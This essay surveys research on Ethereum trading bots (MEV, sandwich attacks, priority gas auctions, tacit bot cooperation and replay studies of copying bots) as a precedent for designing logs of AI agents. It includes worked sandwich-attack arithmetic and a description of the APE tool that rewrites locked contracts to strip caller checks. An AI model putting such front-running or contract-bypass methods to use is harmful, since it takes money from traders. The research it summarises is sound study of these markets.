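# Public blockchain records of trading bots as a precedent for logs of AI agents

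## What a public ledger records about a trading bot

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many independent computers, called nodes, keep in matching copies. The nodes add new transactions in batches called blocks, and each block fixes the order of its transactions. On a public blockchain, or public ledger, anyone can run a node and read the record, and no single party can alter it. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, uses its ledger mainly for payments. Ethereum, which started in 2015, can also store programs, and developers have used it to build exchanges and lending services without a company to match orders or hold deposits.

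Automated trading programs, or bots, work on these exchanges around the clock, and the ledger keeps a public record of every trade they complete. For much of Ethereum's history, outsiders could also see most trades some seconds before they executed.

That much exposure could have kept bots in check. It could equally have given researchers material to study afterwards, given rivals strategies to copy, or let bots that watch one another settle into competing less hard. Ethereum's record goes back far enough to help show which of these happened.

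People who design agent logs, which record an AI agent's actions so that others can check them, have to guess how agents and their operators will behave once others can read the log. Public ledgers offer years of evidence about trading bots, which are similar in that they act on their own, compete with other software for money, and leave a record their operators cannot edit.

### Contracts, gas and the value of going first

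A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that holds assets and runs when a transaction calls it. Ethereum's decentralised exchanges are smart contracts, and most are automated market makers. An automated market maker holds reserves of two assets, called a pool, and trades with anyone who calls it. It uses a formula to set the price from its reserves. Lending services also use smart contracts to hold deposits and borrowers' collateral.

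Every step a contract runs uses gas, Ethereum's unit of computation, and the sender pays a gas price for each unit. Ethereum's documentation page *Transactions* works through the simplest case, a plain transfer, which uses 21,000 units. If the network's base fee is 190 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, or ETH, Ethereum's currency) and the sender adds a tip of 10 gwei per unit, the transfer costs 0.0042 ETH. The network destroys the base-fee part, 0.00399 ETH, and the other 0.00021 ETH goes to the validator that proposes the block. The tip matters most for trading bots, because a higher one can buy an earlier place in the block.

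An earlier place is worth buying because many opportunities go to whoever arrives first. In arbitrage, a bot buys a token on an exchange where it is cheaper and sells it on one where the price is higher. The documentation's page on *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* gives an example in which a bot turned 1,000 ETH into 1,045 ETH this way in a single transaction. A smart contract can make both trades together, so if the sale fails, the purchase is cancelled too and the bot loses only its gas. Bots also race to liquidate loans. When a borrower's collateral falls too far in value, the lending contract lets anyone repay the loan and take collateral worth more than the repayment.

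Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues introduced the term as "miner extractable value" in *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), because miners then produced Ethereum's blocks. The name changed as validators took over in 2022. Nobody has a good figure for the total. In *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, quotes an estimate of 526,207 ETH, about 1.1 billion dollars, for September 2022 to early June 2024. The estimate comes from Flashbots, which researches MEV and writes software for it, and includes validators' ordinary tips. ESMA also quotes a data firm's claim that MEV generated almost half of the trading volume on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges in 2022. ESMA treats all such numbers with caution, largely because of what the ledger leaves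 out.

### One trade, from signature to finished record

A searcher is someone who runs a bot that looks for MEV. When the bot finds, for example, a token at two different prices, it writes a transaction that names the sending account, the contract to call, the amount of ETH to send, the most gas it may use and the highest fees it will pay. The transaction also includes a nonce, which counts the account's transactions, and input data, whose first four bytes identify the function to run and whose remaining bytes supply its arguments. The bot then signs the transaction with the account's private key, and the signature proves that the instruction came from that account.

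Next the bot sends the transaction to a node, which passes it to other nodes, which pass it on again. The transaction now sits in the mempool, the pool of pending transactions that nodes share with one another. There is no master copy of the mempool. Grieve and Seira point out in *The Key Neutrality of Baselayer Markets* that each node keeps its own list, so nodes in different parts of the world log the same two transactions at different times. Their account of the mechanics is clear, though they wrote it for Paradigm, an investor in Flashbots that was arguing to the US securities regulator against intervention.

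While a bot's transaction is waiting in the public mempool, anyone running a node can read it and simulate its result. An imitation bot can copy the transaction, replace the original address with its own, check that the copy makes money and submit it with a higher gas price. To avoid this, a searcher can send the transaction to builders through a private channel, which keeps it out of the public mempool. According to *The Viability of Blockchain Markets under Discrete Clearing and Paid Priority* (2026), the vast majority of trading on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges now goes through private channels.

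A builder then assembles a block from transactions in the public mempool and from bundles, which are sets of transactions that searchers send directly to builders in a fixed order with a payment attached. Each builder tries many arrangements to find the one that pays most, and offers part of the proceeds to the validator. Every twelve seconds the network picks one validator at random to propose the next block. Intermediaries called relays check that the builders' offers are real and forward a short header for each block without its contents. The validator signs the header that carries the highest payment, and the relay releases the full block only after that, so the validator normally commits to an ordering of trades before seeing them.

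This division of labour runs on MEV-Boost, an optional program from Flashbots that ESMA found was used for 85 to 95% of Ethereum's blocks. The Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* describe an upgrade, Glamsterdam, that would make the separation of builder and validator part of Ethereum's own rules. The upgrade still had no date for the main network in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

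Once the other validators have accepted and finalised the block, the bot's trade is part of the public ledger, and changing it would take an attack costing many billions of dollars. However, since July 2025 Ethereum's node software has let operators delete block data from before the 2022 switch to proof of stake, which saves them 300 to 500 gigabytes. Anyone studying the bots of 2019 therefore depends on whoever has chosen to keep the old blocks.

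### A sandwich attack in numbers

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 1,000,000 tokens and charges no fee. Its rule is that the product of the two reserves, here 1,000,000,000, must stay the same after every trade. Someone who pays in ETH therefore receives

tokens out = token reserve × ETH in ÷ (ETH reserve + ETH in).

If nobody else trades first, a trader who spends 10 ETH gets 1,000,000 × 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 9,901 tokens.

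A bot sees this pending order and arranges one transaction on each side of it. This is a sandwich attack, a form of front-running, which means acting on a pending transaction by getting one's own executed first. The bot first buys about 19,608 tokens with 20 ETH. The pool now holds more ETH and fewer tokens, so tokens cost more. The victim's 10 ETH buys only about 9,518 tokens, and this purchase raises the price again. The bot then sells its tokens for 20.39 ETH, a gain of about 0.39 ETH. The victim receives 383 fewer tokens, or 3.9% less, than they would have without the attack.

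Each order carries a slippage tolerance, the largest shortfall its sender will accept, and fails if the price has moved further than that. The attack above works only if the victim's tolerance is at least about 3.9%. Lin, Li and Lai (2026) derive the general formulas for a fee-free pool in *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?*. Under these formulas, a 1% tolerance would limit the bot to a first purchase of about 5.06 ETH and a gain of about 0.10 ETH.

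Fees also reduce the bot's gain. *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory* (Heimbach and Wattenhofer, 2022) gives the corresponding equations for a pool that takes a 0.3% fee on each trade, as the exchange Uniswap does. With that fee, the bot's gain drops from 0.39 ETH to about 0.27 ETH, before any payment for its place in the block.

If the three transactions sit next to each other in the block, the ledger displays the following:

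| Place in block | Sender | Paid into the pool | Taken out of the pool | Reserves afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Address A | 20 ETH | 19,607.84 tokens | 1,020.00 ETH and 980,392.16 tokens |
| 2 | Address B | 10 ETH | 9,518.37 tokens | 1,030.00 ETH and 970,873.79 tokens |
| 3 | Address A | 19,607.84 tokens | 20.39 ETH | 1,009.61 ETH and 990,481.63 tokens |

The ledger also records the time of the block, the gas each sender paid, the contract and function each one called and, in the input data of the second transaction, the smallest number of tokens the victim would accept. It doesn't label the trades a "sandwich" or record the figure of 9,901 tokens, which a reader has to calculate from the reserves as they stood before the first trade. Anyone can do that calculation at any later date and get the same answer, which makes the ledger better evidence for this purpose than most financial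 regulators have had.

### Seen before, seen after

The bot could attack because it saw the victim's order before the order executed, and the victim can discover the attack afterwards from the ledger. People tend to call both kinds of visibility "transparency", but they have different uses. A pending trade is visible for seconds, during which someone can interfere with it. The permanent record comes too late for that, but people can use it to detect what happened, count how often it happens, learn a strategy for next time, or take a case to court. A sender can hide a pending trade by using a private channel, and the ledger will still record the completed trade in full.

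Lin and colleagues find that the profit a bot can guarantee by attacking a pending order depends only on the smallest size the order could be. In the pool above, with a victim whose tolerance is 1%, a bot that knows the order is for exactly 10 ETH can count on about 0.10 ETH. If it knows only that the order is for at least 5 ETH, it can still count on 0.05 ETH. If it knows no minimum size and attacking costs anything at all, no sandwich has a guaranteed profit, although one may still be profitable on average. Even if the order is completely hidden, a bot can profit after it executes. The completed 10 ETH purchase leaves the pool's price out of line with other markets, and a bot that reads only the new reserves in the finished record can earn up to 0.099 ETH by trading the price back into line.

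The ledger does not mark which trades were public while they were pending. In *Sandwiched and Silent*, Mancino and Rezzoli (2025) had to compare each transaction with a separate archive of the mempool, and classed it as private if the archive had not recorded it before it reached the ledger. Anyone studying how early visibility affected bots needs such an archive, and may misclassify public trades that it missed.

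### What neither kind shows

The ledger's most obvious omission is the operator's name. It shows only an address, which is a string of characters, and a person can create as many addresses as they like. Addresses let readers link one bot's trades together, often over years. Daian and colleagues found traders leaving messages for the most profitable bot of the time on a public comment page attached to its address. Several begged for the return of money they had lost when the bot exploited their typing errors, and one of them described being a single parent in a hated job. Nobody could verify the stories. These traders could see which account had their money but not who owned it. A careful operator can also make a bot's trades harder to link. ESMA notes that the two halves of a sandwich attack may come from separate wallets, which leaves analysts to infer the connection.

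The ledger also doesn't record intent. A sender may pay a high fee to get ahead of someone else or just because they are in a hurry. Researchers therefore define attacks by the pattern of trades. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) looks for an address that buys and then sells in the same pool, with the amount sold within 1% of the amount bought and another wallet's purchase in between. Busy traders can produce this pattern by accident, so the study keeps only bots that show it at least 100 times, profit in at least 60% of cases and devote at least a quarter of their trades to it. A single sandwich like the one in the table would not meet these criteria, however obvious it looks. In 36% of the sandwiches the study found on the blockchain Solana, purchases by several other wallets fell between the bot's buy and sell, and the record doesn't show which purchase the bot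 was targeting.

The ledger holds the compiled form of any smart contract the bot uses, because nodes have to run it. Others can read the source code only if someone has published it. Without it, according to *Transactions*, it can be extremely difficult to verify what a transaction will do. The part of the bot that searches for opportunities runs on the searcher's own machines, and the ledger records only the trades it produces.

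The ledger doesn't record trades made elsewhere, and this gap is larger than it may sound. Many bots buy on a decentralised exchange and sell on an ordinary one run by a company, whose trading records aren't public. Mancino and Sevim (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of MEV research, cite a measurement of 233.8 million dollars taken through this kind of arbitrage between August 2023 and March 2025. The ledger shows only one half of each such trade, so a profit can look like a loss.

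The ledger records the outcome of a contest between bots but omits most of the bids that led to it. A bot can replace its own pending transaction by sending another with the same nonce and a higher gas price, and in a priority gas auction, rival bots do this repeatedly to get ahead of each other. Only one transaction per nonce can enter the ledger, so the replaced bids are not recorded. Many never reach the whole network even during the auction, because nodes do not pass on a bid once a higher one has arrived. Daian and colleagues had to set up their own listening nodes to record them.

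### Four meanings of discipline

Whether this exposure disciplined the bots depends on which of four effects "disciplined" means, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The simplest possible effect of a public record is deterrence, where an operator holds back because others are watching. Evidence of deterrence would be harmful conduct falling as visibility rises, or exposed bots behaving better than hidden ones, while there was still money to be made. A drop in recorded activity is not enough, because it can have causes other than restraint. When ESMA found that sandwich bots' trading had fallen slightly on Ethereum, it suggested that the business had become crowded and that the attacks had become harder to detect.

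To punish or exclude an actor, somebody must use the record to fine them, convict them or cut off their access to a service. Hu and Ruan (2026), in *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses*, call the underlying property accountability, meaning that others can attribute misbehaviour and penalise it. They rank it below prevention and warn that it fails when evidence is late or too expensive to submit. The relevant cases are those in which ledger entries led to a penalty for a named person, not just an accusation against an address.

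Visibility may also lead other people to redesign the system. As a small example, exchanges had been suggesting one fixed slippage tolerance for every trade, and Heimbach and Wattenhofer wrote an algorithm that sets it for each trade. In some of their tests, this cut traders' costs by a factor of more than 100. Good evidence of this effect would be a change that designers made in response to conduct they had observed, followed by a measured drop in harm. Harm could fall even if the bots behaved as before, because they would find less to take.

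The remaining possibility is that rivals compete the profit away. Bots would then keep a shrinking share of what they extract while the extraction continues. There is some evidence of this, as ESMA reports that searchers often hand over most of their MEV revenue, sometimes 90% or more. But that money goes to whoever controls the block. If the bot in the worked example paid away 90% of its gain, it would keep about 0.04 ETH, and its victim would still be 383 tokens short.

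## Bots bidding in full view: the recorded priority gas auctions

Before private channels became common, trading bots on Ethereum had to outbid each other publicly. These priority gas auctions are the best-documented case of trading bots competing while they could see each other's bids.

Daian and colleagues recorded the auctions for nine months and concluded that seeing each other's bids may have helped the bots bid less aggressively against each other and keep most of the money. The recordings are reliable, but the evidence for this interpretation is weaker, and later studies suggest different conclusions.

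### Recording what the ledger leaves out

To capture the bids that never reach the ledger, the researchers modified Go-Ethereum, a program that runs an Ethereum node, to log pending transactions and their arrival times. They ran it on six computers in data centres around the world. The system logged an observation each time one of about 256 neighbouring nodes passed on a transaction from a suspected bot. Over nine months, it logged 708,385,840 observations. The number of bids was much smaller, because a single bid usually generated hundreds of observations.

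In a 2019 talk presenting the work of Daian and colleagues, Ari Juels said the team had spent thousands of dollars on cloud computing to see these bidding wars. "Transparency has failed us in this sense," he said.

The team couldn't store every pending transaction on the network, so they kept a list of accounts they suspected were bots. The list began with accounts that had made "pure revenue" trades, in which one transaction makes several trades and leaves the bot with more of every asset involved. The system then added any account that replaced a pending transaction with one at roughly ten times the going gas price. The software treated bids that arrived close together as one auction and ignored any bot that had made fewer than four bids. Grouping bids by time may have combined some unrelated trades, but auctions happened only every few hours, and most of those the team checked by hand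 looked right.

The method looks for bots that raise their bids, which is a more serious limit for studying how bots behaved in general. If a bot bid so high at the start that no others competed, the software would have found no auction.

The nodes also recorded when a bid reached them, which may differ from when it reached the miner or the rival bot. Daian and colleagues note that on such a network nobody can later establish the order in which a block's producer received transactions.

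### Eighty-five bids for one typing error

On 15 November 2018, somebody on the exchange TokenStore offered to buy an obscure token called Free Coin at ten times its market price, probably because of a typing error. A bot that bought the token from another trader and sold it to this one, all in a single transaction, would make about 0.79 ETH, then worth 267 dollars. Two bots tried, and in under 14 seconds they made 85 bids between them. Daian and colleagues published these ten:

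| Seconds | Bot | Gas price bid (gwei) | What happened to the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | First | 25.10 | Replaced |
| 1.593 | Second | 25.00 | Replaced |
| 1.624 | Second | 28.75 | Replaced |
| 1.679 | First | 28.81 | Replaced |
| 4.949 | First | 134.02 | Entered the block and won |
| 5.599 | Second | 133.76 | Entered the block and failed |
| 13.383 | First | 5,834.77 | Too late |
| 13.416 | First | 7,716.48 | Too late |
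| 13.462 | Second | 7,701.08 | Too late |
| 13.759 | Second | 8,856.24 | Too late |

The winning transaction used 113,265 units of gas, so its fee came to 0.0152 ETH, or about 2% of the revenue. The second bot's transaction went into the same block and failed because the offer was gone, but it still used 33,547 units of gas, which cost its operator about 0.0045 ETH. The ledger contains only these two bids.

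Bidding went on for another eight seconds because neither bot could detect that it was too late. A miner drafts a block and then searches for the solution that makes that draft valid, and this miner had apparently drafted its block about five seconds into the auction.

By the end, the bids had risen above the value of the trade. If the second bot had used as much gas as the winner did, its last bid would have cost about 1.00 ETH for a trade that brought in 0.79. Bidding that much could still make sense because losers pay too. Losing at its previous bid of 7,701.08 gwei would have cost the bot about 0.26 ETH, while winning at the higher price would have meant a net loss of only about 0.21 ETH. Economists call this a dollar auction, a game in which people can end up paying more than a dollar for a dollar.

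The figures also suggest how the first bot used what it could see of the second. Every published bid by the second bot fits a rule of starting at 25 gwei and raising by 15% each time. Twelve raises give 133.76 gwei, and 42 give 8,856.24. After its opening bid, every published bid by the first bot is 0.2% above an amount in that sequence. Its winning bid even reached the researchers' nodes 0.65 seconds before the bid it narrowly beat.

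The first bot or its operator had probably worked out the second bot's rule and was bidding just above the next step. If so, watching a rival had made it easier to beat, and neither bot was holding back. The first bot may instead have received its rival's bids sooner than the researchers did, but 0.65 seconds is a long lead when Daian and colleagues estimated typical delays at about 0.1 seconds.

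### Why seeing a rival's bid could keep fees low

Daian and colleagues modeled these contests mathematically with two players, since most of the auctions they recorded had two. The players compete for a prize worth 1. Each can bid at any moment, but must wait briefly between its own bids and raise its last bid by at least a fixed percentage each time. Each player sees the other's bids only after a delay. The loser pays part of its last bid. The auction ends when a miner finds the next block, so nobody knows when it will end. At the time, finding a block took about 15 seconds on average, but could take one second or a minute.

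For comparison, suppose the bids are sealed. Each player makes a single bid that the other can't see, and only the winner pays. If one player bids 0.50, the other can win with 0.51, so the first would have done better to bid 0.52, and so on. Unless the players choose their bids at random, the only stable outcome is that both bid the highest amount allowed below 1, which is 0.99 if bids go up in steps of 0.01. Each then has an even chance of gaining 0.01, and the miner gets almost the entire prize.

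Open bids lead to much the same result if everyone knows when the auction will close, because both players can wait until it is too late for the other to reply.

When bids are open and the auction's end is unpredictable, two bots can do better by taking turns. One makes a low bid, the other raises it by the minimum a moment later, and they keep alternating minimum raises. The bot that is ahead when the block arrives wins. If either bids out of turn or raises by more than the minimum, the other immediately bids so high that nobody can make a profit. Game theorists call this a grim-trigger strategy. The bots' operators can do this without communicating or knowing each other's identity, so any cooperation that results is tacit.

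The threat works only if a player notices quickly that the other has cheated. A cheat gains if the block arrives before the rival can respond, and with an average wait of 15 seconds the chance of a block arriving within *d* seconds is

1 − e^(−d/15).

That chance is 0.7% for a delay of 0.1 seconds. The researchers found that a bot that keeps to the arrangement holds the top bid for about 0.4 seconds at a time. Each turn gives it a 2.6% chance of winning, and it gets more turns if the block still hasn't arrived, so cheating isn't worth the risk. In another example, the players take turns every two seconds but need three seconds to respond to a cheat. Cheating is then worth the risk, and the arrangement fails. A bidder that can't see its rival at all can't punish it in time.

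Daian and colleagues proved that, with values typical of Ethereum in 2018, neither bot could gain by breaking this arrangement while the other kept to it. The proof assumes that the other bot would carry out its threat. It also doesn't establish whether real bots would ever settle into the arrangement, since the same model allows much more aggressive play.

In the model, a bot that raises its bid on a fixed schedule, without looking at its rival's bids, can beat a rival that waits to see each bid before topping it. This can happen when the bot is able to bid again before its rival sees the previous bid, so that the rival is always responding to a bid that has already been replaced. Daian and colleagues call this tactic blind raising and often found it in their recordings, with steps such as 12.5%, 21% or 70%. The second bot's repeated 15% raises in the Free Coin auction look like another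 example.

The researchers who built the model expected sealed bids to become the norm on blockchains with more predictable block times, and sealed bidding did later replace most of Ethereum's open auctions. Priority gas auctions still run on Base, a network built on top of Ethereum, but *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) models the bids there as sealed.

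### Did the bots hold back?

The main evidence that real bots moved towards cooperation is the size of their raises. Parity, which Daian and colleagues describe as the most common node software then, passed on a replacement bid only if it was at least 12.5% higher than the bid it replaced. Bots at first raised by widely varying amounts, but over time the typical raise settled almost entirely at 12.5% or 15%. The researchers interpreted this as a move towards the cooperative pattern, in which every raise is as small as possible. They did not claim that the cooperation was perfect or that the bots followed the model's exact strategy. Juels said in his talk that the researchers didn't completely understand why some bots stayed at 15%.

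Small raises are weak evidence of cooperation, because a bot that isn't cooperating would often make them too. A bot designed to top every rival bid it sees has no reason to pay more than it must. In the researchers' definition of this tactic, the bot raises by the required minimum whenever that puts it ahead.

Other trends in the recordings look more like competition. Cooperating bots would bid slowly and rarely, since every raise gives more of the prize to the miner. In the early auctions most bots made ten raises or fewer, but later auctions had more raises, and the bots made them faster.

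The profit figures are also easy to misread. Across 138,948 pure revenue trades, the winning bot kept a median of 65% of the revenue. Most of these trades had no second bidder, so the figure is weak evidence of how bots treat a rival. It also leaves out the cost of servers and failed bids.

Daian and colleagues plotted 2,135 profits from contested trades. Many were close to zero, but on average the winners kept most of the revenue, and the researchers suspected that the bots were cooperating at the miners' expense. The Free Coin auction suggests a simpler explanation. The winner kept 98% of the revenue because the miner happened to draft its block early. The bots would have needed about 40 raises of 15% each to use up the whole prize. When bidding starts low and stops at random, some auctions will end with plenty of profit left, even if the bots are competing hard.

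Over time, competition pushed out several leading bots after their operators failed to update their strategies. But single bots also dominated for months at a time, and many stayed profitable for long periods. The money available each day fell from 10 to 100 ETH in the early market to 1 to 10 ETH later, a drop that Daian and colleagues link to smaller trades and better-designed exchanges.

The trades with only one bidder could reflect a different kind of cooperation, in which operators who knew each other agreed in private to share out the opportunities and avoid bidding wars. Daian and colleagues thought this entirely possible, but neither the ledger nor the mempool would contain any trace of the agreement.

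Bodisz, Hautsch and Voigt found much higher costs in *The DeFi Dilemma*, a study of arbitrage between decentralised exchanges. Arbitrageurs in their sample gave up an average of 64% of their profit to validators. The authors blame the visibility of pending trades, which exposed bots to copying and led them to bid up fees until little profit was left. They attribute 90.8% of the price differences they observed between exchanges to the risk of front-running, which made it unprofitable to trade those differences away.

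Their 64% is not directly comparable with the 65% in the earlier study, which is a median for a different set of trades, most of them uncontested. Still, the 64% is hard to reconcile with the idea that bots that see each other's bids will generally learn to keep fees low.

### Opening high to keep rivals out

Most traders may not have bid in small steps. In *Price Discovery on Decentralized Exchanges*, Capponi, Jia and Yu (2023) used a commercial archive of the mempool from 18 November 2020 to 10 February 2021, the day transactions from Flashbots' private channel first appeared in a block. They studied six pairs of tokens on the exchange Uniswap and picked out the trades with excessive fees, meaning fees far above those of most other transactions in the same block. If traders were competing to go first, it should have been most obvious in these trades.

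They then checked how many of these trades came from a priority gas auction. They counted a trade if the archive held an earlier version of it, received within the previous five blocks, with the same sender, the same nonce and a lower gas price. The share ranged from 12% for trades between ETH and the dollar-linked token USDT to 27% for trades between ETH and a token called LINK, except for two pairs made up entirely of dollar-linked tokens, where it was about 4%. Among trades with ordinary fees, the share was below 5% for every pair.

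Most of the traders who paid excessive fees had therefore opened with a high bid and left it there, which auction theorists call jump bidding. Capponi and colleagues think they did this to deter rivals. A very high opening bid suggests that the bidder values the trade highly, and since the loser has to pay for a failed transaction, a rival may save money by staying out. Even a rival that could afford to win has reason to worry that topping the bid would mean paying too much. Capponi, Jia and Yu (2026) kept this conclusion in the version published in the *Review of Financial Studies*.

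Jump bidding and the grim trigger both depend on visible bids, and both reduce competition. Under the grim trigger, bots take turns winning and keep fees low, whereas a jump bidder immediately pays the miner a large fee and has the trade to itself. In an intermediate version of the study, Capponi, Jia and Yu (2024) add that well-informed traders kept making high bids in the public mempool after the private channel had opened. This makes sense if they wanted their rivals to see the bids.

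The deterrence is an inference, because nobody can record a bid that a rival decided not to make. If a high bid was never raised, rivals may have given up, or there may not have been any. Earlier, lower bids may also have failed to reach the archive's nodes.

Or the trader may only have wanted to secure a place in a crowded block. Capponi, Jia and Yu (2022) chose this explanation in *The Information Content of Blockchain Fees*, an earlier draft of the study. Using a different mempool archive, from February and March 2021, they found that traders had raised the fee within the same block for only about 1% of completed orders. They concluded that high fees came from congestion, not rivalry. Six months later, with new data and a closer look at the most excessive fees, they decided that rivalry was part of the reason.

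The first archive may have been a poor place to look for rivalry because nearly all of it dates from after the private channel opened, when some of the most competitive bots could already have left the public mempool. Even with good records of what each trader bid and when, the researchers still had to infer the traders' reasons.

### Who else was watching

Human traders could follow these trades too, and some pleaded with the most profitable bot on its comment page. Besides the single parent, they included a student who expected to have to sell a car to pay for the semester and a man who wrote that he had lost his whole village's money. Daian and colleagues report no refunds, and no sign that the complaints changed how the bot traded. Philip Daian told BNN Bloomberg, in *Flash Boys Trading Bots Are Running Wild on Crypto Exchanges*, that the team had found more than 500 bots on just six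 exchanges, making up to 20,000 dollars a day.

Miners could read the ledger too, and Daian and colleagues saw this as a threat to the whole system, because very profitable trades could give miners a reason to rewrite the record. In one block, a bot exploited a pricing error at the exchange Bancor and took in 101.6 ETH, almost all of it profit, while the miner's standard reward for the block was 3 ETH. A miner with enough computing power might find it worthwhile to replace recent blocks with its own versions and take such trades for itself, which the researchers called a time-bandit attack. They put the cost of renting enough computing power to rewrite a day of Ethereum's history at about 1.78 million dollars. In their example, a miner who did this after a token's price had tripled could make 2 million dollars by inserting itself as the buyer in a day's worth of old trades. They did not report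 that anyone had carried out such an attack.

The researchers' own publications also seem to have helped the bots. In August 2017, some of them warned about arbitrage in a Hacking Distributed blog post, *The Cost of Decentralization in 0x and EtherDelta*. They watched ten token markets on the exchange EtherDelta for 24 hours and found 45 opportunities, worth a total of 14.7 ETH (about $4,470). They also built a simple bot to test whether the profits were real, and 7 of its 12 orders succeeded. They estimated that an arbitrageur could make about $2,500 a day.

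Other bots soon outcompeted the researchers' own. Most of the bots that were profitable when the researchers wrote their 2019 paper had started shortly after the blog post, and Juels called the warning a self-fulfilling prophecy. The timing alone doesn't prove that the post attracted them, because investors were putting a lot of money into new tokens that summer and the extra trading would probably have attracted bots anyway.

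The evidence is better for the effect of GasToken, which some of the researchers released in March 2018. It let users store gas when it was cheap and draw on the store later to get part of a transaction's gas refunded. A bot that did this paid for fewer units of gas, so it could offer a higher price per unit and move ahead of its rivals at the same total cost. The amount of gas that bots paid for in each trade dropped sharply after the release. By 2019, according to Daian and colleagues, a bot could not compete for these trades without GasToken.

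## Replay experiments: how much a copying bot could have taken

A bot watching the mempool can see both its rivals' bids and the trades behind them, so it can copy those trades. Researchers have replayed old transactions with a simulated copying bot to estimate how much it could have earned.

The method works because a smart contract always gives the same result when the same instructions are run from the same starting point. Researchers rebuild the blockchain's balances as they stood just before a past transaction, replace that transaction with the copier's version, and check whether the copier ends up with more money after fees. They repeat this for every transaction in the period and add up the profits. This lets them test hundreds of millions of transactions without taking anyone's money. However, the copier's victims can't react in a replay, so they keep sending the same transactions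 in the same way, however much the copier takes from them.

### Swapping one address for another

Qin, Zhou and Gervais (2021), in *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value*, tested a very simple copier on all 883 million Ethereum transactions from December 2018 to early August 2021. For each transaction, the copier replaced the sender's address with its own wherever it appeared and ran the result. It didn't need to work out what the transaction was for.

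*The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Livshits and colleagues, 2023), a later study, describes a transaction that this method could have copied. A token called GANGSINU had a faulty function that let anyone create any number of new tokens. Somebody used it to create a quadrillion, which they could have sold for 36.6 ETH. A copying bot only had to make the same call first, with its own address in place of the sender's.

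The simple copier could have profited from 188,365 transactions, or about one in 4,700, and made 57,037 ETH (35.37 million dollars) over the 32 months. But more than 41,529 ETH came from three transactions within nine blocks, in which somebody seems to have been exploiting a faulty contract. The other transactions would have made an average of about 0.08 ETH each.

This copier could rarely have profited from copying ordinary trading bots. Qin and colleagues counted 1,151,448 arbitrage trades in the same period, and it could have profited from only 1,268 of them. All the arbitrage trades ran through smart contracts, and many operators had probably protected theirs against copying.

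The usual protection is a caller lock, which stops the contract unless the call comes from an address its owner has approved. A copier that sends the same instruction from a different address gets nothing. A trader can also store the profit's destination address in the contract, because a copier can easily replace an address that appears in the transaction. Traders adopted such defences quickly, according to the 2023 study. Copying had therefore changed how bots were built, but the changes protected the bots' profits and did not restrict what the bots did to other people.

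### Getting round the lock

A caller lock stops other people from using a contract, but they can still read its compiled code on the ledger. Qin and colleagues built a program called APE to test how much a copier could gain from that code.

APE first runs a promising transaction on its own machine to see which account profits. It then repeats the run as an outsider and records which checks block it. Next, it writes its own version of the locked contract that omits those checks and sends the profit to APE. It tests the whole transaction and drops it if the copy would lose money. These steps took 0.07 seconds on average, at a time when Ethereum added a block about every 13 seconds.

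The researchers replayed a year of transactions, from August 2021 to July 2022, on Ethereum and on BNB Smart Chain, another blockchain that runs the same kind of contracts. APE tried address swapping first and rewrote contracts only where it had to:

| Blockchain | Method | Transactions copied | Profit in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | Address swapping | 43,979 | 13.87 |
| Ethereum | Rewritten contracts | 26,127 | 135.08 |
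| BNB Smart Chain | Address swapping | 516,128 | 13.25 |
| BNB Smart Chain | Rewritten contracts | 52,799 | 29.45 |

The totals are 148.96 million dollars on Ethereum and 42.70 million on BNB Smart Chain. On Ethereum, rewriting contracts raised the average profit per transaction from about 315 dollars to about 5,170.

Most of this money would have come from attacks on faulty contracts, and much less from ordinary trading. The researchers examined by hand the 100 most profitable Ethereum transactions for which APE had rewritten a contract, which made up 84% of the profit from rewriting on that chain. Twenty-nine of them belonged to 13 known attacks and would have earned the copier $73.74 million. Another 55 were arbitrage trades and liquidations, worth only $8.66 million. On BNB Smart Chain, APE could have copied 22 more known attacks, for $22.39 million.

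APE could have taken a further 28.58 million dollars on Ethereum through a flaw that nobody had reported. A contract holding deposits let any caller choose where to send them. Another contract actually collected the money, but APE could have repeated those transfers with itself as the destination. It found this serious security hole by imitating routine payments, without identifying what was wrong.

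The figure of 148.96 million dollars comes mainly from a few large thefts and one flaw that no thief had noticed, so it is a poor estimate of what a copier could take from ordinary trading bots.

### Winning every race

Both studies used assumptions that favor the copier. In the 2023 replay, the copier is a miner, so it can always put its own transaction first, and it may also see transactions sent through private channels. But no miner produced every block, and one that produced a tenth of them could have copied only about a tenth of the transactions, making about $15 million on Ethereum on average.

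The researchers also ran APE live for 26 days on Ethereum without sending any of its copies. APE found 4,045 transactions it could have copied, and 99.68% of its copies were ready before the next block arrived, which is good evidence that it was fast enough. The researchers did not estimate what it would have earned against real competitors.

A copier that isn't a miner has to see a transaction before it can copy it. In the summer of 2021, Qin and colleagues ran their simple copier for a week on a node connected to up to 200 others, again without sending any transactions. It found 166 transactions to copy. The finished ledger for that week contained 576 copyable transactions that had offered a gas price, and another 89 that had offered none and had probably reached miners privately. The node had missed most of the public ones, which the researchers attributed to its having too few connections.

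*BACKRUNNER* (Shou, Ke and colleagues, 2024) examined 158 transactions from 54 attacks between January 2023 and May 2024. Only 17 were visible to the public before they entered the ledger. Most of the others had gone through private channels, so better connections would not have helped a copying bot much. A replay that starts from the ledger can easily count a profit that no outsider had a chance to take.

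The experiments also treat fees unrealistically. The simple copier outbids its victim by one wei, the smallest unit of ETH, and nobody bids higher. In reality, several bots may try to copy the same transaction and start a bidding war like the one in the Free Coin auction.

Shou and colleagues demonstrated this in September 2023 with a trap on BNB Smart Chain. They put assets worth 3,000 dollars in a contract with a deliberate flaw, then sent a public transaction to steal them. At least six bots tried to take the assets first, making 189 bids in less than 600 milliseconds and raising the gas price from 10 to 60,000 gwei. Fees used up more than 80% of the money, leaving less than 500 dollars. This was a single small test, but the researchers found a milder version of the same problem in the 17 visible attacks, where fees and payments to builders used up more than 30% of the money that bots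 rescued.

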